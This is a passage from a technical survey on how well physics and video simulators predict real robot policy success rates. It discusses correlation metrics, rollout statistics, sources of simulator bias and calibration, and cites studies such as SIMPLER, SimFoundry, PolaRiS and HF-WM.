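Method A is the best in reality on all four tasks, but the simulator ranks it last. The simulator reverses the whole order on each task, so the correlation within each task is -1. Yet over all 16 pairs, Pearson correlation is 0.92 and Spearman is 0.88, both higher than the figures for *H2RBench*.

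The real benchmark does much better than this on MMRV, which is calculated within each task. MMRV was zero for pick-and-place, below 0.04 for insertion and for a longer task of putting toys in a box, and 0.171 for stacking bowls, with an average of 0.060. When *H2RBench* left stacking out, the average MMRV improved to 0.023, but the pooled Pearson correlation fell slightly, from 0.894 to 0.887. Leaving out AMPLIFY had a larger effect, raising the correlation to 0.924 and cutting MMRV to 0.007, because a single method can account for most of the disagreement when there are only four.

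*H2RBench* also differs from SIMPLER in that it tests different policies in simulation and on the physical robot. It trains one on simulated robot demonstrations and the other on real robot demonstrations, using the same training method and human videos for both. The results can show whether simulation identifies the better method, which is the benchmark's purpose, but not whether the simulator gives the right failure probability for any particular policy.

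Training also adds noise to success rates. *H2RBench* repeated some of its simulated experiments with three random seeds, which change the network's starting values. On stacking, one method's success rate averaged 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points across the seeds. A single training run could easily make that method look better or worse than the others.

### Success rates from a few rollouts

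Each success rate in a correlation is an estimate. If rollouts are independent and the true success rate is $p$, the standard error after $n$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a policy that succeeds in 15 of 30 rollouts, the estimated standard error is 9.1 percentage points and the 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be 35% or 65%.

Simulated success rates are also imprecise when there are few rollouts. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs 10 episodes per task and notes that this leaves a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to detect differences smaller than 10 points.

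The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. A policy that succeeds in all 10 trials gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. The Wilson interval corrects this by using

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured success rate and $z$ is now simply 1.96. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which generates robot policies with the help of language models, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result from 10 trials. Three of them show the difference.

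| Successes in 10 trials | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

If a policy fails with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent rollouts is exactly $(1-q)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.14, so 20 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to about 14%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for the success rate after the same 20 successes, which allows a failure probability of nearly 17%. The limits differ because the survey uses a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.

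A small number of real trials can be too few to check a simulator's estimate of how often a policy fails. Suppose a policy has a failure probability of 1% in one simulator and 10% in another. If the real robot completes 20 rollouts without failing, the result is compatible with both simulators.

All these intervals assume independent rollouts. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot has been running continuously. If someone knocks the camera slightly out of place, every rollout until it is fixed has the same fault. Twenty such rollouts provide less information than 20 independent ones, so the intervals should be wider than the formulas make them.

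Many papers don't report enough for a reader to calculate even the simple interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling multi-fingered robot hands and found that only 70 of the papers reported how many trials a success rate was based on.

### What more rollouts do to the correlation

Noise in the success rates usually lowers a correlation, so a small number of real trials can make a good simulator look bad. If a group of policies has true success rates around 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each policy gets 20 real trials, the measured rates have a standard error of about 9 points. The earlier formula for $r$ then gives a correlation of only about 0.49 between the measured rates and those from a perfect simulator.

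More rollouts should therefore raise the correlation if the simulator is reasonably accurate. Using RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues compared the simulated scores of eight policies, from about 520 rollouts each, with the RoboArena leaderboard and found a Pearson correlation of 0.989. The correlation rose with the number of trials. They attribute this to the greater diversity of environments and tasks, but averaging out random noise would also raise the correlation. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the number of rollouts fixed and varying only the number of different scenes.

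Fisher's interval for a correlation of 0.989 with eight policies is about 0.94 to 1.00, whether each policy has 50 rollouts or 5,000, because the calculation uses the number of policies and not the number of rollouts. The interval is high enough to support ranking agreement across this range of policies. The correlation doesn't test failure probabilities, because the leaderboard comes from pairwise comparisons of policies.

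Another limit of adding rollouts only in simulation is that the real success rates stay as uncertain as before. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first started its simulated rollouts from the same positions as its real ones, which kept the comparison fair but left few trials and wide intervals. It then ran each policy from 200 random starting positions in simulation. The intervals narrowed and the correlations became more stable, but the number of real trials stayed the same.

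Badithela and colleagues found a similar limit when they estimated real performance from a few paired rollouts and many simulated ones. Adding simulations narrowed their intervals only up to a point, and not at all when the paired results had a low correlation. This correlation is between the results of individual paired rollouts, and it can be low even when policies' average rates are highly correlated.

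### Which comparisons survive the noise

A few rollouts are usually enough to rank two policies whose success rates are far apart. If one policy's true success rate is 80% and the other's is 20%, five rollouts of each will put them in the right order about 97% of the time, and ten of each will do so more than 99% of the time. A small experiment is therefore enough for a developer who wants to discard a failed training run.

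The number of trials needed to tell two policies apart rises quickly as their success rates get closer. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most real-robot studies run far fewer.

By this standard, the real order of SIMPLER's best policies on the can task is uncertain. RT-1 (15%) succeeded in 69 of 75 real trials, RT-2-X in 68 and RT-1 (converged) in 64. The gap of five successes between the two RT-1 checkpoints has a 95% interval of roughly -3 to 17 percentage points if the trials are treated as independent. Since all three ranking errors on this task involve these policies, the simulator's order, rather than the order from the real trials, may be the correct one for some of the pairs. The poor scores for the four best policies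 are therefore weak evidence against SIMPLER, but this task also provides little evidence that SIMPLER can rank good policies.

Nishizawa and colleagues report a similar case. In eight of nine comparisons, the same policy did better in both simulation and the real trials. Random guessing would match the real trials at least that often only 2% of the time. In the ninth comparison, the two policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. Nishizawa and colleagues count this as one ranking error, which chance in the real trials might explain because the real rates were so close. Chance is much less likely to explain why the second policy's simulated success rate was nearly 39 points above its real one.

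Newer statistical methods reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test doesn't allow this, because each extra check adds another chance that noise will look like a real difference. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test for 10 to 50 trials that needs up to 32% fewer trials at the same level of reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes another, called N-SCORE, which can use partial-credit scores instead of plain success or failure. Partial credit can help show which policy is better with fewer trials, but a higher average progress score doesn't show how often the robot fails.

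No stopping rule helps much when failures are very rare. Suppose policy A fails in 1% of rollouts and policy B in 2%, and each gets 20 real rollouts, which is an ordinary number. In 59% of such experiments, the two policies have the same number of failures, usually none. A has fewer failures in only 28% of experiments, and B wrongly looks better in the other 13%.

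## Why physics simulators can shift success rates and keep the order

More rollouts reduce random noise but not a simulator's systematic errors, such as a simulated cup that is slightly too wide. Errors like this can change every success rate and still leave the policies in the right order.

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share $R$ of real rollouts. The simulator spoils a share $h$ of those successes, for example because an odd-looking image makes the policy miss the cup. It also rescues a share $c$ of the failures, for example because a badly gripped cup doesn't slip. The simulated success rate is then

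$$S=(1-h)R+c(1-R)=c+(1-h-c)R$$

If $h$ and $c$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, the simulated success rate rises linearly with the real one, so Pearson correlation is 1 and MMRV is 0. With $h=0.3$ and $c=0$, real success rates of 90% and 80% become 63% and 56% in simulation, and failure rates of 10% and 20% become 37% and 44%.

The order can also survive when $h$ differs between policies. In SIMPLER's drawer-opening results, the simulated rate is 26% below the real one for the best policy, and 34%, 43%, 53% and 94% below it for successively weaker ones. A weaker policy probably has less margin for error, so the same disturbance ruins a larger share of its successful attempts. This widens the gaps between policies but preserves their order. The order can reverse when a disturbance ruins a larger share of the better policy's successes. If $h$ is 0.3 for a policy that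 succeeds 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that succeeds 80% of the time, their simulated rates are 63% and 64%, so the simulator ranks the worse policy higher.

### Camera images that differ from the training data

A policy trained on real camera images can perform worse on rendered ones because they look unfamiliar. This usually makes its success rate lower in simulation than on the real robot.

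*PolaRiS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that turns a short video of a room into a simulated scene. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the room as many small coloured discs that a computer can render from any viewpoint. The scenes look realistic to a person, but the policies' simulated scores did not reliably match their real ranking. Jain and colleagues suspect that small differences in lighting, rendering flaws and missing shadows between objects are the cause. They also ran experiments with real hardware in the loop to separate the effect of images from the effect of motion, and the results suggested that the images were the main source of error.

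Simulation doesn't always lower every policy's success rate by the same amount. In that study, the rate dropped most for one of the five policies, which was built on a general vision-language model called PaliGemma. The suspected reason is that this policy started without earlier training on robot data.

Nishizawa and colleagues tested the effect of images more directly by damaging only the background of a scene and leaving the robot, objects and physics alone. In one version they cut a large hole in the simulated ceiling, which is visible to the policies through fisheye cameras on the robot's wrists. On a task of putting a pen in a box, one policy fell from 25 successes in 80 rollouts to 7, while the other went from 1 to 4. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 24 successes to 3. On a similar task with tape, a smaller hole reversed the order, with one policy falling from 15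 successes to 1 and the other from 14 to 9. All these policies are based on the same generalist policy, π0.5, so bad images can affect two policies differently even when they share an origin.

### Controller settings

A policy outputs a target for the arm, and a controller turns the target into motor forces. Its main settings are stiffness, which determines how hard the arm pulls towards the target, and damping, which resists fast motion. If $x_t$ and $Q_t$ are the gripper's real position and orientation at step $t$ of a recorded motion, and $x'_t$ and $Q'_t$ are the simulated ones, Li and colleagues chose SIMPLER's settings to minimise

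$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lVert x_t-x'_t\rVert+\arcsin\frac{\lVert Q_t-Q'_t\rVert_F}{2\sqrt2}\right)$$

The first term is the distance between the two positions, and the second is half the angle between the two orientations. The sum is zero only if the simulated gripper follows the real path exactly.

Any remaining error in how the simulated arm responds tends to make simulated success rates too low. A policy trained on recordings of the real arm has learned to work with that arm's delays, so it may stop a faster or slower arm in the wrong place. All policies use the same arm, so this error affects them more evenly than many others do. Still, a policy that carries out many commands before it looks at a new image has less chance to correct a drift. Nishizawa and colleagues' policies carry out 8 or 16 commands at a time, depending on the task.

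Developers can reduce the error by choosing what the policy outputs. Jain and colleagues tested only policies that output joint positions, because errors build up faster with joint velocities. *SimFoundry* also uses joint positions, and it sets the controller's gains higher in simulation than on the real robot so that the simulated arm follows its commands more closely.

### Friction and mass

A wrong friction value can raise or lower the success rate. If friction is too low, objects slip out of the gripper more often than they should, and if it is too high, a poor grip holds. Few developers measure it. *SimFoundry* gets the mass and friction of each object from Google's Gemini model, and Nishizawa and colleagues also use a language model's estimates. PolaRiS calculates mass from a default density unless the user enters a value.

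To see how much such guesses matter, Jain and colleagues randomly varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller's gains by up to 10%. Every policy did worse, but the correlation between simulated and real performance stayed at 0.76 or higher, and they report that the simulator still reflected the policies' relative performance. As in SIMPLER's tests of mass and friction, the ranking changed less than the success rates.

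Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately introduced an error that biases their simulator's success rates upward. Their physics engine, MuJoCo, treats contact as slightly soft, so a firmly held object can gradually creep out of the gripper. To stop this, they attach an object to the gripper as soon as the inner surfaces of both fingers touch it. They acknowledge that this rule suppresses failures caused by slipping. If two policies grip equally well, the rule may not affect their order. But the simulator can't estimate how often a cup slips out of the gripper, because the rule prevents slipping.

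### Object shape

*SimFoundry* generates a 3D model of each object from an image, then approximates it with simpler convex pieces, which have no hollows, so that the simulator can calculate contact quickly. With video from a single camera, the model's size and shape may not fully match the real object's. Putting a marker into a simulated cup becomes harder if the opening is too narrow and easier if it is too wide. Every policy is tested on the same inaccurate cup, but an error in the rim may not affect a policy that lifts the cup by the handle.

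The paper measures this accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 when the rebuilt and true surfaces match. Fully automatic scenes scored between 0.81 and 0.92, and three minutes of manual correction per object raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.99. The paper doesn't measure how much these differences in shape change a policy's success rate.

Small errors can have obvious effects, though. When the same researchers rebuilt their tasks in PolaRiS, the reconstructed table was slightly uneven, so a marker could roll away. They added an invisible flat surface to hold the objects.

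### Simulator behaviour that a policy can exploit

A well-known example of an optimistic error comes from navigation. The 2019 Habitat Challenge was a contest for navigation policies held entirely in the Habitat simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a policy that did better in the simulator would also do better on a robot.

The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, and imported a 3D scan of each layout into the Habitat simulator. Nine policies then drove a small wheeled robot between five waypoints, with the same starting positions, directions and goals in both the real and simulated rooms. Three trials for each route gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

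In simulation, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time. On the real robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Kadian and colleagues also scored each run by path length. A failed run gets zero, and a successful one gets the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The correlation for this score was 0.60, and the simulator misordered 9 of the 36 pairs of policies.

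Much of the problem arose because the robot slid along obstacles in Habitat, while the real robot stopped when it touched them. The policies had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and some had learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat made this more rewarding by measuring each step as a straight line from start to finish, even when that line went through a wall. The simulator could therefore record a path shorter than the shortest possible one.

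This error varied widely across policies. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, one policy's average path score fell from 0.80 to 0.44, while another's stayed at 0.37. A policy trained only on real recordings can't learn to exploit a simulator's errors, but it can still benefit from them by accident. For example, a clumsy grip works better than it should in a simulator that attaches objects on contact.

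### Tuning a simulator for correlation

Kadian and colleagues proposed treating the design of a simulator as an optimisation problem. If $\theta$ stands for the simulator's settings, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\; r\big(S(\theta),R\big)$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real scores of a fixed set of policies. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, the one for path score rose from 0.60 to 0.875, and the number of misordered pairs fell from 9 to 5.

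Turning off sliding removed a flaw in the simulator, so it improved the correlation and also brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones. According to the published averages, the mean absolute error in the path score fell from 0.14 to about 0.05.

But the objective does not require this. Pearson correlation ignores a uniform shift, so a simulator whose success rates were all exactly 40 points too low would have a correlation of 1, the same as one whose rates were all correct. It would also score higher than a simulator whose rates were all within two points of the truth but whose errors varied slightly, so the search can select the less accurate settings.

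The chosen setting for movement shows that a less realistic setting can give a higher correlation. Real robots don't move perfectly, but the search selected a simulated robot that did. Kadian and colleagues think this suggests that their model of the random error may not match reality. They also used the same nine policies to pick the settings and measure the final correlation, so 0.844 probably overstates how well the simulator would do with new policies.

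The objective suits the purpose of choosing among policies, because a simulator that gets the average success rate right is useless for that if its rates don't correlate with the real ones across policies. Someone who also wants accurate rates could add the squared difference between simulated and real rates to the objective, which would penalize a uniform shift.

### Correct order with large errors in SimFoundry

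More recent experiments with robot arms show how much agreement on policy rankings can differ from agreement on success rates. *SimFoundry* compares real and simulated success rates on seven tasks, with 25 rollouts for each policy and task. Each object's starting positions come from a five-by-five grid that covers the same area in simulation and reality. The exact positions may not match, so the experiment compares overall rates rather than individual rollouts.

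Five generalist policies attempted the four easier tasks without extra training. For the three harder tasks, the researchers trained three of the policies further on 50 real demonstrations per task. Across the seven tasks, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV averaged 0.018. The table below shows errors in percentage points, calculated from the published success rates.

| Task | Policies | Pearson | MMRV | MAE | MBE |
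|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 47 | -47 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 0.915 | 0.000 | 39 | -39 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | 0.067 | 21 | -21 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 0.016 | 8 | +5 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | 0.016 | 15 | -15 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 | -2 |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | 0.016 | 10 | +8 |

The two tasks with a perfect MMRV have the largest errors. When stacking dishware, π0 and its successor π0.5 both succeeded in 100% of real rollouts, but in only 34% and 64% of simulated ones. (A rate of 34% isn't possible with 25 rollouts, so it may come from a different number of rollouts.) A third policy, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 40% of real rollouts and none of the simulated ones. MMRV is zero because the simulator correctly ranks GR00T last, and the order of the other two doesn't count because they tie in reality. The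 advice in *SO-101 Bench* to read simulated rates as an upper bound would be wrong here.

The simulated success rates were much more accurate for putting a marker in a cup. Every policy's simulated rate was within eight percentage points of its real one, so physics simulators can get success rates nearly right on some tasks.

The errors are large on the harder tasks partly because a robot has to complete several steps to succeed. If each of four independent steps succeeds 95% of the time in reality and 80% of the time in simulation, the whole task succeeds 81% of the time in reality but only 41% in simulation. *SimFoundry* also suggests that small reconstruction errors can push a policy into situations unlike its training data, where it fails.

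In the marker-storage task, the robot has to open a drawer, pick up the marker, put it in and close the drawer. The three policies succeeded in 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated rollouts of the full task. When the simulation started with the drawer already open, the rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%. Most of the simulated failures therefore seem to involve opening the drawer. The real robot must have opened it in at least 48%, 60% and 32% of rollouts, since those are its success rates on the whole task.

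The paper uses the simulations with an open drawer to predict real success on the whole task, which raises the correlation from 0.915 to 0.981. This is a sensible way to improve the ranking. But the simulated rate of 52% and the real rate of 48% are for different tasks, so their similarity is weak evidence that the simulator gives the right failure probability.

### Changing the policy to suit the simulator

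Jain and colleagues train each policy for another 1,000 steps before testing it in PolaRiS, so that the simulator's images are less unfamiliar. The training mix is 10% simulated demonstrations and 90% original data. The roughly 350 simulated demonstrations come from 15 scenes that don't appear in the test.

They then compared five policies in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy in each scene. Their score gives partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting an object. The average Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.83, and the same simulated evaluations had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena. Both are good results for a tool meant to rank policies, although Jain and colleagues say there is "lots of room for improvement" in matching absolute performance.

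The extra training also makes the policy tested in simulation different from the original policy tested on the robot, which is trained without the simulated demonstrations. Jain and colleagues allow for this, as long as the same recipe produces each simulated policy from its real counterpart. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a failure probability measured this way applies to the modified policy, and the original may fail more or less often.

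*SimFoundry* compares its system with PolaRiS on its own seven tasks and reports an average correlation more than 0.59 higher. However, the SimFoundry researchers wanted to test unmodified policies, so they left out the extra training that PolaRiS's developers consider necessary. They report that a version of π0.5 with this training did better in PolaRiS, but they exclude it from the comparison. The result is good evidence that SimFoundry works better with unmodified policies on scenes its researchers built, but weak evidence against PolaRiS as its developers use it.

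Three policies in the PolaRiS results succeeded in 20%, 48% and 0% of real rollouts of the trash task, but all three scored 0% in simulation. A downward shift in success rates can preserve the order only if the policies still succeed sometimes in simulation.

### Correcting the rates with a fitted curve

If a simulator is always wrong in the same way, a user could correct for the error. They would test a few policies both in simulation and on the robot, fit a curve from simulated to real success rates, and use it to adjust the simulated rates of new policies. When $h$ and $c$ are the same for all policies, a straight line corrects the rates exactly.

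SIMPLER's drawer-opening results look ideal for this. Leaving out the checkpoint that had only two real trials, the best-fitting line through the other five policies is

$$\text{real rate} = 15\% + 1.14 \times \text{simulated rate}$$

The average error falls from 20 percentage points to about 2. For a new policy of the same kind on the same drawers, the corrected rate would probably be more accurate than the raw one.

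A fairer test is to predict the failure rate of a policy left out of the fit. A line fitted to the four weaker policies predicts that the best one will fail in 12% of real rollouts. It failed in 5 of 27, or 18.5%. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference, but the same noise also affects the rates used to fit the line.

The line also gives implausible predictions at both ends. It predicts a real success rate of 15% for a policy that never succeeds in simulation, and more than 100% for any policy that succeeds in over 74% of simulated rollouts. An S-shaped curve would keep the predictions between 0% and 100%, but there would still be no data to fit it for highly reliable policies, whose failure probabilities matter most.

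A line relating simulated to real success rates on one task also doesn't carry over to another. In *SimFoundry*, a simulated success rate of 20% corresponds to a real rate of 60% for π0.5 storing a marker, but 4% for GR00T N1.6 serving fruit. Each task would need its own curve, and therefore its own real trials with several policies.

Even on a single task, the simulator's error may differ between policies. Nishizawa and colleagues tested two policies on each of three tasks in three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated rollouts per policy. The mean absolute error over the 18 success rates was 31.4 percentage points. Their simulator misordered the policies in one of the nine comparisons, which involved picking up and placing a cup. It underestimated the first policy's success rate by 2.5 points (37.5% instead of 40%) and overestimated the second's by 38.75 points (73.75% instead of 35%).

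No fixed adjustment corrects both errors. A rising curve can't match both measured real rates, because it would predict a higher real rate for the second policy than for the first. The measured rates are uncertain (the 95% interval for the second policy is about 18% to 57%), so a gently rising curve could still fit the true rates. But that curve would turn a 36-point difference in simulation into a small predicted difference in reality, and the user would be relying almost entirely on the real trials.

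How a policy was trained can make the problem worse. *SimFoundry* reports results for three versions of π0.5 on the task of storing a marker.

| Training demonstrations | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 60% | 20% |
| Real only | 20% | 60% |
| Simulated and real | 60% | 92% |

The first and third versions have the same simulated success rate, so any curve gives them the same corrected rate. Their real rates differ by 72 points, which is far too much to be chance if each had 25 rollouts. Training on simulated demonstrations seems to raise simulated success much more reliably than real success.

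Even fitting a separate curve for each training method may not be enough. The same paper describes four policies for a two-armed robot that throws away trash, all trained on 1,000 simulated demonstrations. They differed only in how many object variations the demonstrations included. The policies succeeded in 97% or 98% of simulated rollouts, but their success rates on the real robot were 0%, 9%, 28% and 45%.

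## How video simulators and automated judges change the measured failure rate

A video simulator's errors come from the images it generates and from the person or program that watches them and decides whether the robot failed. It has no friction value to set, unlike a physics simulator, whose errors come from approximations such as wrong friction values and simplified shapes.

### One rollout, step by step

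In Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, the surgical video simulator that Zbinden and colleagues built, the policy and the video model take turns, as in RoboWorld, starting from the first camera image of a real trial. The policy outputs a sequence of movements, and the video model predicts the 12 images that would follow from the first 12 movements, covering 1.2 seconds. The policy then receives the last image and outputs new movements. This continues for 750 or 1,000 steps, depending on the task, and then a person or a trained classifier labels the video a success or a failure.

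Other groups set up the loop differently. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Google DeepMind team generates four views at once, one for each of its robot's cameras. The team stops each rollout after eight seconds, and people score the videos. In *WorldEval*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the video model the internal signals from which the policy calculates its movements, instead of the movements themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 then judges the result by answering a question such as whether the apple is on the plate.

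### Errors that build up

A video model generates each new image from its earlier ones, so a slightly misplaced cup in one image carries over into the next. The system in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* keeps compressed copies of recent images and discards older ones. Its developers added a little noise to the past images during training to make the system less sensitive to its own mistakes. It can run for more than ten minutes at 15 images a second on one consumer graphics card.

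Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, measured how quickly the errors grow. They gave their video model the first image and the recorded movements from each of ten episodes lasting 61 to 105 seconds, then compared the generated images with the originals. In a version trained only on short clips, the squared pixel error typically grew about 68-fold between the first and last 3.2 seconds. It grew about fourfold after they trained the model on whole episodes and gave it a memory that keeps the first image and a sparse record of older ones.

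The errors that accumulate in video simulators are well documented, but pixel error doesn't show how much they change the measured failure rate. They probably raise it in most cases, because a policy that receives blurred or distorted images tends to make mistakes it wouldn't make on the real robot. The errors grow over longer tasks, so the same simulator may estimate the failure rate fairly accurately for picking up a cup but greatly overestimate it for clearing a table.

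A video model that uses only recent images can also make an object vanish if the arm covers it for several seconds. If the target vanishes, the robot fails at a task it would have completed. But if a glass vanishes from the robot's path, the robot can no longer knock it over, so the simulated rate of that failure falls. Davies and colleagues show a rollout in which a shoe reappears in the right place after the robot's hand has covered it, which is encouraging but only one example.

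### Contact that goes wrong

The Google DeepMind team shows a generated video in which a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. The team says contact is still hard to simulate, especially with small objects.

Zbinden and colleagues describe two opposite errors in simulated handling of a surgical needle. The needle sometimes snaps into a misaligned gripper, which turns a failed grasp into a success, and sometimes falls out of a gripper that holds it correctly, which turns a success into a failure. The first error was more common overall, which fits the 14-point optimistic bias in their simulated success rates.

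Some of that bias might come from the test conditions, though. Each real attempt had a one-minute limit. If each simulator step corresponds to one image, the simulated attempts could last 75 or 100 seconds, which would give a slow policy extra time to finish.

The WorldSimProbe benchmark tests contact directly, using the LIBERO physics simulator as the reference. One test supplies movements that never bring the robot into contact with an object and checks whether the video model leaves the object alone. Davies and colleagues report a score of 85.7 for PrimeSim and between 57.8 and 77.5 for five other models, where higher is better. On another test, which covers the response to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping, PrimeSim scored 37.1 and none of the others scored above 25. Whether a robot drops or breaks something depends on contact, and these scores suggest that current video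 models handle contact poorly, although the scores are not error rates.

### Too few failures in the training data

Researchers usually train video simulators on recordings of people steering a robot successfully. These recordings show many grippers closing on a cup and lifting it, but few closing beside the cup and missing it. When a policy misses slightly, the simulator may still generate video of the gripper lifting the cup, which makes the simulated failure rate too low.

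The clearest evidence comes from the surgical simulator, whose optimistic bias more than doubled when Zbinden and colleagues left failures out of its training data. For knot tying, the version trained without failures still had better agreement scores than the version trained with them, with an MMRV of 0.017 versus 0.050 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92 versus 0.84.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), Tu, Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in other video models. They used a second network to infer the robot's movements from each generated video, then compared them with the movements the model should have followed. For one model, OSCAR, the error was 60% higher on failed attempts than on successful ones. They conclude that existing models tend to generate successful-looking outcomes even when the movements should cause a failure. However, their successful examples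 came from a public dataset and their failed ones from separate robot sessions, so unfamiliar scenes might account for part of the difference.

Tu and colleagues' own model, HF-WM, learns about failure without recordings of it. They take a successful motion and alter it, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the arm. No real video of the altered motion exists, so the model generates four candidate videos. One program scores how well the arm follows the altered movements, and a vision-language model scores the physics using a checklist that includes whether objects float or pass through each other. Further training then makes the model more likely to generate high-scoring videos. Before this training, a cup could hang in the air after the gripper released it, so no judge could have seen that it was dropped. After the training, the cup fell. The gap in movement error between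 failed and successful attempts shrank from 13% to 2%.

The text instruction can make the simulated results even more optimistic. Tu and colleagues found that a video model may show what its text prompt describes instead of the physical effects of the robot's movements. If the prompt says to put the cup in the box, the cup may end up in the box whatever the arm does. They therefore use the same neutral prompt for every robot video. WorldEval gives its video model the actual instruction, so this error may affect its results.

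### Simulated and real success rates

The Google DeepMind team's simulator ranks policies well but underestimates their success rates, the opposite of the bias in the surgical experiment. The team tested it on five tasks with a two-armed robot, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in other languages. Errors in simulating contact with small objects may be one cause of the underestimate. The simulation's eight-second limit may be another, if the real trials gave the robot longer to finish.

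The team also tested scenes unlike the training data. It used an image editor to change the first image by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to move, then recreated the scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. The Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but the predicted success rates were again too low. Both scores compare conditions for a single policy, so they show that the simulator can predict which conditions are hard, but not how well it ranks policies.

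In a further experiment, the team used a video simulator to search for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team reproduced both failures on the real robot, using props. Video simulators are valuable for this kind of search because they can reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen in ordinary use, because the team chose scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request.

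Li, Zhu and colleagues built WorldEval to rank policies, and say they don't try to reproduce each policy's real behaviour exactly. They tested four policies on a two-armed robot, with 40 rollouts per task. On three tasks, WorldEval averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.044, compared with 0.411 and 0.261 for the physics simulator they used as a baseline.

The results depended heavily on how the robot's movements were described to the video model. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success was 0.939 with the policy's internal signals, but -0.333 and -0.862 with two other ways of encoding the movements, so in those versions the better policies tended to look worse. Because the internal signals differ from policy to policy, the video model could learn to associate certain policies' signals with success without predicting what each movement does. It would still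 rank those policies well, but its failure rate for a new policy might be meaningless.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* compares policies at several stages of training, on tasks that include handling ropes and piles of small objects. It reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance, which supports using the simulator to choose a checkpoint but doesn't show that the simulated failure rates are accurate.

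HF-WM has the closest match between simulated and real success rates. Tu and colleagues took six generalist policies from RoboArena, with 90 real sessions for each, and had GPT-5 judge the generated videos. The Pearson correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. The entire MMRV comes from two policies that tied in simulation but differed by one success in reality. The mean absolute error was 2.41 percentage points, or about two of each policy's 90 sessions. A video simulator can thus get both the order and the average success rates nearly right.

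However, the test was easier than a full simulated rollout. HF-WM received the session's first image and the policy's sequence of movements, which apparently came from the real run. The policy did not have to respond to generated images, so a flaw in an image couldn't cause it to make a mistake. The result is good evidence that HF-WM can predict the outcome of known movements, but weaker evidence about a new policy that has to choose its movements from generated images. With only six policies, Fisher's interval for the correlation runs from about 0.84 to 1.00. The 90 sessions per policy are also too few to test a failure probability of one in 1,000.

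### When the reference is another simulator

Some studies compare a video simulator with a physics simulator instead of a real robot. This makes large tests easier to run, but perfect agreement would only show that the video model reproduces the physics simulator, including its errors.

Davies and colleagues tested eight policies in both PrimeSim and LIBERO, starting from the same 300 positions. The policies' success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Its success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7.

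A comparison model, an openly available video generator adapted to the same tasks, had a Pearson correlation of 0.91. That would count as strong in many studies, but the model was least accurate on the best policies.

| Success in LIBERO | Success in the comparison model | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | -12.0 |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | -12.7 |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | -18.3 |

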